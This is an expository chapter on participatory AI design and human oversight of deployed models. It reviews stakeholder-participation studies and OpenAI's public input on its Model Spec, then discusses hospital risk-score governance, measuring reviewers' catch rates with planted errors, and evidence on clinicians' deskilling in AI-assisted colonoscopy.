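It also matters who chooses the options. Nurses with a veto over thresholds of 20 and 30 still can't propose hiring another night nurse instead. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) uses a scale that reflects who sets the agenda. Organisers can consult people by asking them to rank options, include them by letting them discuss existing options, or collaborate with them on new ones. At the far end of the scale, participants own the process, which means they help decide how it works as well as what it produces. Critics call a process "pseudo-participation" when people only select or evaluate choices that others have defined. The paper uses the scale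 to describe these differences, not to argue that every project should hand over ownership.

Even a vote may not express what a person currently thinks. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a project in which a participant trained a machine-learning model of their preferences. For an unspecified time, the model would then vote on the participant's behalf about how to allocate resources, even if the participant changed their mind.

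### How much power participants usually get

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* applied its scale to 80 research articles on AI systems designed with participatory methods. Most of the projects only consulted people.

| What participants helped to shape | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| The user interface, including explanations of outputs | 80 |
| The system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| The model, for example its input features, its objective or its decision threshold | 8 |
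| Whether to use AI at all | 0 |

The zero is partly due to how the researchers chose the articles. They looked for projects that had designed an AI system, so they would probably have missed a project that dropped the idea after residents objected. This selection accounts less easily for the other figures.

Project leads chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and one interviewee described the method as "just talk to some of your friends". Only three projects involved community stakeholders throughout.

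Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners about why this happens. Even those who wanted to share power found that their organisation's priorities, timetable and resources largely determined who took part and what they could discuss. Project owners usually decided who counted as a stakeholder, what role each person had and whether the group needed to reach a consensus.

Some limits on participation are reasonable. One interviewee called full participation "an absurd argument" because a participant who joined in every decision would have no time for anything else. Many projects used stand-ins instead. In one, educators imagined themselves as children to help design a system for children. A hospital that asks a physician what patients would want is also using a stand-in, and the physician may guess wrong.

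Giving users a say in the interface can still help, as when nurses at Duke helped improve the Sepsis Watch screen, but a better screen can't fix a model that predicts the wrong thing.

### What guidance promises and what companies do

The projects in that review came from published research, where participation may be more ambitious than in ordinary business. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared what companies do with the reasons official guidance gives for involving stakeholders. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, the World Health Organization, government bodies and civil society groups. They excluded guidance from private companies so that they could compare commercial practice with the aims of outside organisations.

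The documents claimed five main benefits. The last column below gives the researchers' own estimate of how much current commercial practice contributes to each.

| Claimed benefit | Organisations (of 29) | Contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing the power to decide | 26 | Very low |
| Understanding the social and technical setting | 26 | Medium, for a limited group of people |
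| Anticipating risks | 22 | Medium, for a limited group of people |
| Increasing public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
| Enabling public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Low, and limited in scope |

The fourth benefit includes the idea that participation makes a system more transparent and so helps people decide how far to trust it. More organisations wanted participation because it would shift power or bring in knowledge. The counts show how many organisations gave each reason, but not whether participation delivers the benefit.

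Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 people who said they worked on AI, asking most questions about one specific system, and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each. The most common reasons for involving stakeholders were to understand their needs (58%) or concerns (52%), to make the system easier to use (48%) and to meet customers' expectations (41%). Only 14% wanted to increase public trust, and 11% wanted to give agency to the people the system would affect.

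Companies mostly involved people who would use the product or knew the field:

| Group outside the company | Respondents who involved it | Respondents who said the system affected it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical end-users | 58% | |
| Domain experts | 23% | |
| Affected people who don't use the system | 11% | 32% |
| The general public | 4% | 28% |

At most about one in seven systems that affected the public had public involvement, and at most about one in three that affected non-users involved them. The researchers found no significant sign that companies were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. For the public this is weak evidence, because only about five of the 130 respondents (4%) reported involving the public, too few for the test to detect anything but a very large difference.

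Developers, executives and lawyers most often decide the scope of participation. When respondents were asked who set it, 44% named the development team, 35% senior executives and 35% the internal legal team. Only 14% named someone responsible for ethics, and 9% named a researcher who studies users.

Companies also tended to consult people late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which can only start once there is something to test. Eight of the ten interviewees said that most outside involvement happened in the later stages. None described setting the system's objective together with its intended users or the people it would affect. Nearly all said that their own management or a customer's management had imposed the objective, although three used outside views to check whether it was worth pursuing.

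In the hospital, this would mean asking nurses about the colour and wording of an alert after the vendor had already chosen what the score predicts. The vendor might also treat the hospital's managers as its customers and never speak to a ward nurse. Kallina and colleagues list this distance between suppliers and affected people as an open problem.

Their sample has several weaknesses. They recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so they relied on people's own accounts of their experience. Respondents were mostly men based in the UK. The advertisement mentioned stakeholder involvement, which may have attracted people who already cared about it. If so, the researchers suggest, stakeholder involvement elsewhere could be even narrower. The percentages describe how these respondents remembered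 their projects and aren't rates for the whole industry.

### Why companies consult so few people

Companies most often consult people who can tell them what will sell. One interviewee told Kallina and colleagues that management cared only about whether customers would buy the system. Consulting anyone else costs money and can produce unwelcome answers. Eight of the ten interviewees described possible conflicts between what stakeholders said and the company's commercial interests, and seven described conflicts with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One had felt pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". This interviewee had also identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management responded only to the possible damage to the company's reputation.

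Several interviewees tried to represent users' interests inside the company, and nearly half said the main difficulty was getting anyone to act on what they had learned. A hospital buying a model could therefore ask the vendor whether it consulted people and what it changed afterwards.

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) adds intellectual property and scale to the list of obstacles. A company may not want outsiders to see how its product works. It also hopes to sell the same product in many places without paying for new consultations in each, but participation depends on local knowledge. The six workshops in Geneva took up to 174 hours of participants' time in total. A vendor that repeated them at 200 hospitals would need up to 34,800 hours and would still have to reconcile the answers.

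A vendor that sells to 200 hospitals spends much less by consulting one of them than by consulting them all, but the other 199 may enter their readings at different times or have fewer nurses at night. The vendor could limit the cost of wider consultation by settling general questions with a small panel and letting each hospital decide its own thresholds and workflow, but only if the product allows hospitals to change those settings.

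### Consultation that lends legitimacy

Sloane and colleagues use the term "participation-washing" for participation that makes a project look legitimate without changing who holds power. They compare it with international development schemes in which powerful agencies manufactured the consent of local communities. Some city planning authorities require workshops before they approve a project, but these can become a performance in which experts ignore what residents ask for.

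"Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work means labelling images, correcting a system's mistakes or supplying data by using it, often without pay and sometimes without knowing. Consultation is usually short and happens at particular stages. Participation as justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides. The paper describes this as very difficult in a company that must make a profit.

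A nurse who explains to a physician why a score is wrong, or records why they rejected it, is doing work that may improve the vendor's product. Sloane and colleagues recommend asking people for consent, letting them opt out and paying those who contribute. The hospital could at least count this work as part of the nurse's shift.

*The urban right to AI* (2026), which examines AI in public spaces, warns that organisations can adopt the suggestions they like while keeping control of the agenda. They can then truthfully say that they changed the system in response to the public, even if they rejected every suggestion that would have required them to give something up.

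These are mainly arguments about power, and neither work measures how often consultation fails to change a decision. Kallina and colleagues provide some evidence that companies resist unwelcome advice, but it comes from only ten interviews. An unchanged decision doesn't prove bad faith, because the participants may have agreed with it or the organisation may have had a good reason to reject their advice.

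An outsider can tell these cases apart more easily if the organisation records what people proposed before the decision, what it changed and why it rejected the rest. It should also record which options were already closed when it consulted them. If the hospital signed a five-year contract in March and consulted its nurses in April, the nurses didn't help decide whether to buy the score.

### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

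OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, consulted people about its Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. It has published enough about the consultation to show how people's preferences became rules, and where they did not. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their native language.

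The participants judged possible responses to prompts rather than reviewing the Model Spec itself. OpenAI showed each of them between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the best answer. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt from best to worst and explained their choices. They also scored criteria that OpenAI had written for judging the responses and added their own.

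OpenAI then asked a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, to rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is an imperfect measure of public approval of the Model Spec. The ranking model was trained on human preference data, so it may have favoured popular responses even where the text was unclear. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably affected how the model interpreted the rules. And if agreement means ranking two responses in the same order, random rankings would agree half the time.

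OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In one, a language model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed, but this second method wouldn't work for a million participants because a researcher couldn't read all their answers.

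OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, weighing them against safety policy, other planned changes and risks that participants couldn't see in individual examples. OpenAI did not check with the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

One adopted change clarified the rule on political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a commercial summary of the exercise, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content", while the new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on any political subject. OpenAI's October version of the Model Spec (2025) contains the new wording. It allows a model to write a persuasive speech for an election candidate, but not a letter that exploits a particular neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

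OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals. Many participants favoured political content tailored to particular people, and many wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), another commercial summary, reports that the company rejected tailored political content because it risked large-scale political targeting of individuals, and deferred erotica pending more research and product work.

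The adopted change and the rejected political proposal concern the same section of the Model Spec. OpenAI places this section at the "root" level, where neither users nor developers can override a rule. Participants' answers helped clarify the rule, but OpenAI kept its substance. This fits the company's stated policy, announced with the survey, of being less likely to accept changes to higher-level rules.

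OpenAI had a good argument for rejecting tailored political content. A participant who sees one persuasive message can judge whether it is useful, but not what would happen if a campaign sent a different message to each of ten million voters, so ranking single responses was a poor way to collect opinions about that risk. But OpenAI could have explained the risk to a smaller group and asked them to discuss it for a few days, so the argument doesn't show that the company alone should decide. OpenAI itself concludes that larger changes need more deliberation and expert input.

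The public had no vote at the final stage. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that a broad group from different departments approves the final text. People outside the company can send feedback. On the scale above, the public was consulted, while OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the answers and made the decision.

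Other exercises have similar limits. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) discusses a project to extend the rules for Anthropic's models with feedback from about 1,000 Americans, and PRISM, a collection of preferences from 1,500 English speakers. It concludes that participants in such projects provide input but have no power over the final model. *Editorial Alignment* (2026) warns that participation in AI development can shrink to collecting data, with people's answers averaged instead of discussed.

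Averaging people's views is a problem when they disagree for good reasons. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that a single set of rules for everyone falsely assumes consensus and can erase minority views. It calls for outside regulation as well as participation, because AI companies currently decide privately what counts as appropriate behaviour for a worldwide audience. OpenAI released its survey data, so other researchers can at least examine the disagreements. The company has also suggested that future models could have several sets of defaults reflecting different values.

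### Dividing authority in the hospital

The hospital has an advantage over OpenAI because it can meet the people who use its risk score. But inviting them to a committee doesn't settle which decisions the committee makes. One workable division of authority would be:

| Decision | Who must be heard | Who decides | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to use a score, and for what purpose | Ward staff and patients, before any contract | Mixed committee | The accountable owner |
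| The alert threshold | Developers, physicians and nurses | Mixed committee | Nurses, if the alerts exceed what a shift can check |
| How to respond to one alert | The patient, where possible | The nurse or physician treating the patient | A more senior clinician who takes over the case |
| Whether to suspend the score | Whoever reported the problem | The owner, or a named deputy at night | Nobody, until the committee meets |
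| Whether to restart it | Staff who reported the problem and the independent challenger | Mixed committee | The owner |

The accountable owner is one senior person who answers for how the hospital uses the score, such as the deputy medical director. In a committee of nine, each member may assume that someone else is watching the model. The owner must control the budget and be able to switch the score off. Someone whose promotion depends on a successful launch would be a poor choice.

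The committee could include two ward nurses, an intensive-care physician, a developer from the hospital's data team and a patient representative, with the rest drawn from other wards and management. Any member should be able to put an item on the agenda, including a proposal to solve the problem without AI. Otherwise, the nurses could have to choose between two thresholds even if they think the hospital needs more staff.

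The independent challenger is someone who did not build, choose or promote the model. The challenger tests the vendor's claims on the hospital's own data and looks for reasons not to use the score. Before the committee decides, the challenger should submit any objections, and the owner should answer them, in writing. A small hospital might borrow a statistician from another hospital, who could also find it easier to give an unwelcome opinion.

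Duke put part of this into practice when it set the Sepsis Watch threshold to fit the number of high-risk alerts one nurse could handle. The nurses' capacity limited the developers' choices, even though the nurses had no formal veto. A written rule would protect that limit if a later manager wanted to send them more alerts.

Nurses also need to be free to override an individual score without asking permission, and without the pressure from managers that some advisers in the Polish employment offices faced. The hospital could tell managers not to set targets for how often staff agree with the score, and refer any complaint about pressure to follow the score to the committee.

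Overriding the score protects one patient, but a fault may affect every ward. Any nurse should therefore be able to ask for the score to be suspended, and the owner or deputy should have to reply within, say, an hour. They can use the same kind of calculation as for the alert threshold. If *p* is the probability that the score is faulty, they should suspend it when

*p* > H_off / (H_off + H_on)

Here H_off is the harm from switching off a score that works, and H_on is the harm from leaving a faulty one running for the same length of time. If H_on is three times H_off, they should suspend the score once they think there is more than a 25% chance that it is faulty. A complaint from one nurse might not raise their estimate above 25%, but similar complaints from three wards on the same evening probably would.

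Switching off a working score can also harm patients. At a threshold of 30, suspending it for a day would remove correct warnings for about 24 patients, though nurses would notice some of these patients anyway. The hospital can reduce the harm by planning extra ward rounds for days when the score is off, which would also make the deputy less reluctant to switch it off.

This division of authority affects who answers for mistakes. Suppose a proper check takes four minutes, but a nurse spends 54 seconds on it and follows a wrong score. The nurse may have done everything possible in the time available. If the owner approved that workload, the owner should answer for the missed error. Otherwise, the nurse who signed off would take the blame for an error that others could have prevented, and the hospital would have little reason to fix the workload.

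The committee could also apply the EDPS's standard for effective oversight before launch, by withholding approval until the score's owner shows that nurses can catch its errors. The owner might test nurses on simulated cases that include wrong scores, at the pace of a normal shift. The test would need about 96 decisions on wrong scores to estimate how often nurses follow them, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. It would need more if each nurse's decisions tend to be similar to one another.

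This requirement has drawbacks. Nurses who know they are being tested may be more alert than usual, so a good result wouldn't guarantee good oversight six months later. The test also takes staff time and could delay a score that would help patients. Current practice has errors too, and the hospital doesn't usually ask nurses to prove that they can detect deterioration without a score. As a reasonable compromise, the hospital could require evidence that nurses with the score do at least as well as nurses without it, then start on two wards while collecting more evidence. If nurses with the score do worse, adding a policy that a nurse must review every score wouldn't solve the problem.

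### What the law can add

Participation and oversight of outputs need separate legal rules, because a hospital can provide either without the other. The European Union's AI Act offers only general encouragement for participation. Kallina and colleagues quote a passage that favours "an inclusive and diverse design" and the involvement of stakeholders. They expect companies to rely on guidance documents, which usually aren't binding, both for the details and to show auditors that they have complied. Because the Act's wording is so general, a company might claim to have involved stakeholders after a few usability tests.

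Kallina and colleagues want the law to require earlier participation. The AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already require impact assessments, in which an organisation examines the possible effects of its plans. The researchers suggest requiring one at the start of a project, including an account of how the developers agreed on the system's objective with the people it would affect. For the risk score, the vendor would have to record who accepted transfer to intensive care as a measure of deterioration. A nurse or patient could then object before the developers trained the model.

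Kallina and colleagues also suggest creating standards for participation that laws could refer to. Standards can be more specific than laws and easier to revise. But companies would want to influence them, and the researchers warn against weakening guidance to suit commercial interests. They want civil society groups, especially those representing people at risk, to have real power in the drafting.

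Some evidence suggests that legal pressure affects what companies do. In the survey, 28% of respondents said they involved stakeholders to meet legal requirements, and those respondents ranked this as their second most important reason. Half of the interviewees also mentioned legal considerations. One had asked domain experts for their professional approval because the company didn't want to break the law. However, such consultation may produce only what the company needs to defend itself. Earlier research cited by Kallina and colleagues found that technology companies associated the GDPR mainly with commercial and legal risks and less with ethical obligations.

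Compulsory participation could therefore lead to the same empty workshops that Sloane and colleagues describe in city planning. A law that requires a meeting is easy to enforce because an inspector can ask for the date and attendance list, but checking whether anyone listened is much harder. A better rule would also require the organisation to publish what participants proposed, how it responded and which decisions it had already made.

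Laws can also take decisions away from participants. People in the public sector told Delgado and colleagues that legislation had required them to use AI tools to assess risk. Participants could therefore discuss how to use a tool, but not whether to use one. A legislature that wants to consult people on whether to use a tool has to do so before it passes the law.

Rules on oversight are hard to enforce from written policies alone. An inspector assessing whether a hospital's nurses can challenge a model's score in practice would need to know how many alerts each nurse receives, how long a proper check takes, and what happened to the last nurse who asked to have the score switched off.

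## Feedback after launch and the upkeep of human skill

When a nurse rejects a model's wrong score, later patients benefit only if somebody finds out why it was wrong and changes something. Nurses must also remain able to recognise wrong scores after years of working with the model.

### From a rejected score to a changed model

Suppose a nurse sees a score of 12 for a patient who is grey and breathless. If the hospital's feedback loop works, this is what happens:

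1. The nurse calls a physician anyway and reports the score as wrong.
2. The nurse picks a reason from a short list, such as "old readings" or "patient looks worse", and can add a sentence.
3. A named person sorts the day's reports. Loose sensors go to the equipment team, and a fault that may affect every ward goes straight to the score's owner, who can suspend it.
4. A developer and a physician examine the remaining cases together. They find that this patient's pulse reading was nine hours old, and look for other scores with the same problem.
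5. They change the model, the threshold or the instructions. Here they add a warning to the screen for any score that uses an old pulse reading.
6. They test the change on past cases and record it in the model card.
7. Someone tells the nurse what they changed, or why they changed nothing.

If each step works for 80% of reports, about 21% get through all seven steps. Many are never filed, because rejecting a score takes one click and reporting it takes two minutes. Others stop at the third step because nobody is assigned to sort them. A nurse who never hears back has little reason to report the next error.

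In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of how developers monitor and govern machine-learning models in use. They found many tools for single steps, such as detecting changes in the incoming data, but few systems that connected those steps into a closed loop. Monitoring software often produces alarms without explaining what changed or what to do about it, so teams ignore them or switch them off. Responsibility for a failure may be spread across developers, data engineers, outside vendors and users.

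One system in the review does use feedback after launch. Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology, uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. When the diagnosis and prediction differ, clinical administrators inspect the case and feed their findings back into the monitoring. Nirujan and colleagues point out that the extracted diagnoses can be wrong. And if a radiologist has copied the imaging model's mistake into the report, the two will agree and nobody will inspect the case.

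The review also reports that in 85 open-source projects that used software for fairness, privacy or explanation, developers mostly logged technical information such as training metrics and rarely logged results for subgroups of people. Across 53,925 other open-source projects, tools for tracking experiments were much more common than tools for checking a model after launch. Hospitals and banks may keep better records than open-source developers, but the review found few studies of long-term use in real organisations.

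The 44 studies gave human oversight less attention than accountability or compliance. Nirujan and colleagues list several open questions, including which cases people should review, who should review them, how to settle disagreements between reviewers and how to use their feedback afterwards. Their selection of studies is uncertain because, when two of the researchers independently decided which full papers to include, their agreement was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They settled the differences by discussion.

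### Why the override rate proves little

Many organisations could count overrides easily, and a manager might take a rate above zero as proof that people are checking. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of 1,000 yes/no cases and reviewers override 5% of its outputs. These are the two extremes:

| | Every override was right | Every override was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 50 | 0 |
| Right outputs rejected | 0 | 50 |
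| Errors accepted | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy after review | 100% | 90% |

The same 5% rate fits perfect oversight and oversight that doubles the number of errors. In the notation used earlier, where *a* is the model's accuracy and *c* and *w* are the shares of right and wrong outputs that people follow,

override rate = *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)

Even if the hospital knows *a*, it can't work out both *c* and *w* from one number.

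A change in the rate is also ambiguous. If overrides fall from 5% to 2%, the model may have improved or the nurses may have stopped checking. Sánchez proposes override rates as a safety indicator but says researchers still need to validate them. A hospital could at least use the rates to decide where to look. If one ward overrides 1% of scores and another with similar patients overrides 12%, someone should visit both.

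### What to record

To interpret an override, the hospital needs the person's first judgement, the model's output, the final decision and the later outcome. These four cases show why:

| First judgement | Model | Final decision | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening | Stable | Stable | Collapsed | The nurse gave up a right answer |
| Stable | Stable | Stable | Collapsed | The nurse and the model both missed it |
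| Worsening | Stable | Worsening | Needed intensive care | The nurse caught the model's error |
| Stable | Worsening | Worsening | Needed intensive care | The model corrected the nurse |

Without the first judgement, the top two rows would look identical, although the model clearly misled the nurse only in the first. The hospital should also record the model's version and the time of each entry, since a "first" judgement entered after the nurse has seen the score isn't independent. As before, a random sample of cases would be enough.

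The outcome is often the hardest part to get. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a hospital that treats a patient after an alert never learns whether the patient would have got worse without treatment. Nirujan and colleagues note that leaving some patients untreated would show this, but that ethical or legal rules may forbid it. The hospital could instead ask two physicians to judge from the patient's record, without seeing the model's score, whether the patient was getting worse at the time of the alert.

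Recording a reason is useful when people accept an output, too. Sánchez cites an opinion article by Sokol, who recommends that clinicians be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation with reasons other than that an AI produced it, and that they record those reasons. A nurse who gets 40 alerts per shift could realistically do this only for a few serious decisions.

### Retraining on answers the model suggested

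Developers may want to use reviewers' final decisions as new training data. This is risky if the reviewers merely agreed with the model, because the model then learns from its own answers.

Suppose 50 patients bled while taking heart drugs that kept their pulse steady, and the model rated 45 of them as stable. If nurses accepted 40 of those ratings, the new training data would label at least 40 of the 50 patients as stable. Retraining on these labels, which nurses would appear to have confirmed, would reinforce the model's original mistake.

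The same data would also make a poor test of the model, because the model appears more accurate when people check it less carefully. The reviewer in the earlier example follows 95% of the model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If the model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, its output matches the reviewer's final decision in 855 + 60 = 915, so its measured accuracy would be 91.5% instead of 90%. If the reviewer accepted every answer, measured accuracy would be 100%. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same danger for AI agents that learn from users' approvals.

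Independent judgements limit this problem. Developers can record whether each label is a later outcome, a judgement made before the reviewer saw the model's answer, or a decision made after the reviewer saw it. They can then leave the last kind out of training and testing. If reviewers judge 20 randomly chosen cases a day without the model, the hospital will have 600 independent labels in 30 days.

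The nurses' labels can still be wrong. If unaided nurses are right 75% of the time and the model 90%, training on the nurses' answers alone could make the model worse. It would be safer to use disagreements between the nurses and the model to find cases that need a closer look, and to retrain only after physicians have examined those cases or the outcome is known.

### Planting errors to see who catches them

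Records of when people override a model's outputs are informative only if someone later learns which outputs were wrong. A more direct way to measure oversight is to plant outputs known to be wrong and count how many of them people catch.

Airports have an established version of this, called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. It records whether the screener reports the threat, then notifies the screener that it was fictional. Airports can therefore measure detection even though real threats are extremely rare, and screeners get regular practice spotting threats.

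Suppose the hospital plants 40 errors and reviewers catch 26, or 65%. The 95% interval is approximately

0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 40) = 0.65 ± 0.15

so the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. Narrowing the margin from 15 points to 5 would take about 350 planted errors, which at four minutes each would use 23 hours of reviewers' time.

The result also helps to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If they caught 13 in the same month, and real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the model probably made about 13/0.65 = 20. Reviewers would then have missed about 7. The ends of the interval give a range of 3 to 13 missed errors.

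The test should also include correct outputs, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Suppose the same reviewers, who catch 65% of errors, also reject 12 of 120 correct outputs, or 10%. If the real model is wrong 5% of the time, they would catch about 33 of the 50 errors in 1,000 yes/no cases but reject 95 correct answers. Their review would therefore add more errors than it removed.

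Planted errors must not endanger anyone, so the hospital should never replace a real patient's high score with a low one. For people who review charts, images or draft messages, it can add an invented patient or an old case to the queue. The software should reveal the test as soon as the reviewer decides, and block any resulting message or order. Ward staff can't examine an invented patient in person, so they would need separate practice sessions, where they would know they were being tested.

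Staff should know that the hospital plants errors, but not when it does so, and they should help write the rules. Individual results are too uncertain to justify discipline. A nurse who catches five of eight planted errors has a catch rate of 63%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 31% to 86%. A low rate across a whole ward may be due more to workload than to the nurses. If managers use the results to punish people, staff will try to identify the tests instead of improving their checks.

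People may learn to spot the tests anyway. Invented patients may have unusually tidy records, or colleagues may warn each other. The catch rate would then rise while real errors continued to get through. Planting copies of errors the model has really made, and replacing them often, should make the tests harder to spot. The hospital can also audit a random sample of real outputs and compare the results with the catch rate. If reviewers catch 90% of planted errors but the audit shows they missed half of the real ones, the tests have become too easy to recognise.

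### Bainbridge's irony of automation

Someone who could once catch a model's errors may lose the ability through lack of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, an operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline as the system becomes more capable, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. Automation usually takes over the routine cases first, which leaves the operator with the rare and difficult ones but without the routine practice that would help with them.

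The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 highly experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each endoscopist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date determined whether the tool was on or off.

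The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma or cancer.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
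| Before introduction | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. On the table's figures, a trial comparing AI with unaided work over the same period would have found that AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, even though the unaided rate had been higher before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this lower baseline may explain part of the benefit reported in earlier trials.

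The study can't show that AI caused the decline. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 procedures in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so the patients or the pace of work may have changed. The researchers had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which could have revealed rushing. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

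Even if AI did cause the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Three months is a short time to lose a skill after an average of 27 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists became less focused and less motivated when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them. A lapse in attention could be easier to reverse than a lost skill, though a missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient in either case.

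The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). This suggests that most of the missed growths were less serious, though advanced adenomas were too rare for a firm conclusion.

### A contrary result from Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

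| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced endoscopists did better with AI, but afterwards they performed about as well as they had before using it. The experienced endoscopists showed no significant change at any stage. The study therefore found neither deskilling nor lasting improvement.

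The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the Polish endoscopists switched between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it by the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may disappear once the AI is gone. This would be only partly reassuring, because most hospitals that adopt AI intend to keep it, and their staff will have to cope with its occasional failures while using it every day.

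The Norwegian study could also have missed a decline. It excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may have been the ones the Polish endoscopists overlooked. The inexperienced group gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of its seven members did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

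Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which endoscopists' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and improved among those who were already good at it. Again, added experience could have hidden an effect of the AI. Together, these studies justify measuring unaided performance, but not assuming that it will decline.

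### Keeping skills in practice

The Polish endoscopists worked without AI in nearly half of their procedures after its introduction, but their detection rate still fell. If AI was the cause, regular work without it was not enough to maintain their skill. People may also need to know how well they perform without AI. Measuring this takes time, because each endoscopist did only about 34 unaided procedures in the second period, too few to measure one person's detection rate to within 10 percentage points. A centre could report pooled results every quarter and individual results once a year.

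Working without AI can harm patients if the AI helps. Sánchez cites a randomized trial in which AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. At those rates, every 100 unaided procedures would miss adenomas in about 14 more patients than aided ones. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI, so working without it would not harm their patients in this way. With images or charts, staff can avoid this harm by making their own judgement before seeing the model's answer, which also produces the independent record described above.

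Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff to protect their attention and having procedures to preserve their skills, but they don't test either. A hospital could have each nurse who reviews a model's scores spend one week in four assessing patients on a ward. The nurse would get practice and a break from the screen, but would need time to catch up on changes to the model.

Case conferences could extend the shared error reviews described earlier to all disagreements between staff and the model, including those in which the model was right. Participants should give their opinion before hearing the outcome, because errors look obvious afterwards. The organisers should add a few randomly chosen cases in which the nurse and the model agreed, since mistakes they shared would otherwise never come up. It is unclear whether such meetings preserve unaided skill.

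Juniors, by contrast, may never acquire a skill if the model does the work for them. The evidence from colonoscopy is fairly encouraging. The inexperienced Norwegians did no worse after using AI, though all had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that using AI during initial training improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but it studied only six endoscopists. In both studies, the trainees still did the whole procedure while the AI pointed things out.

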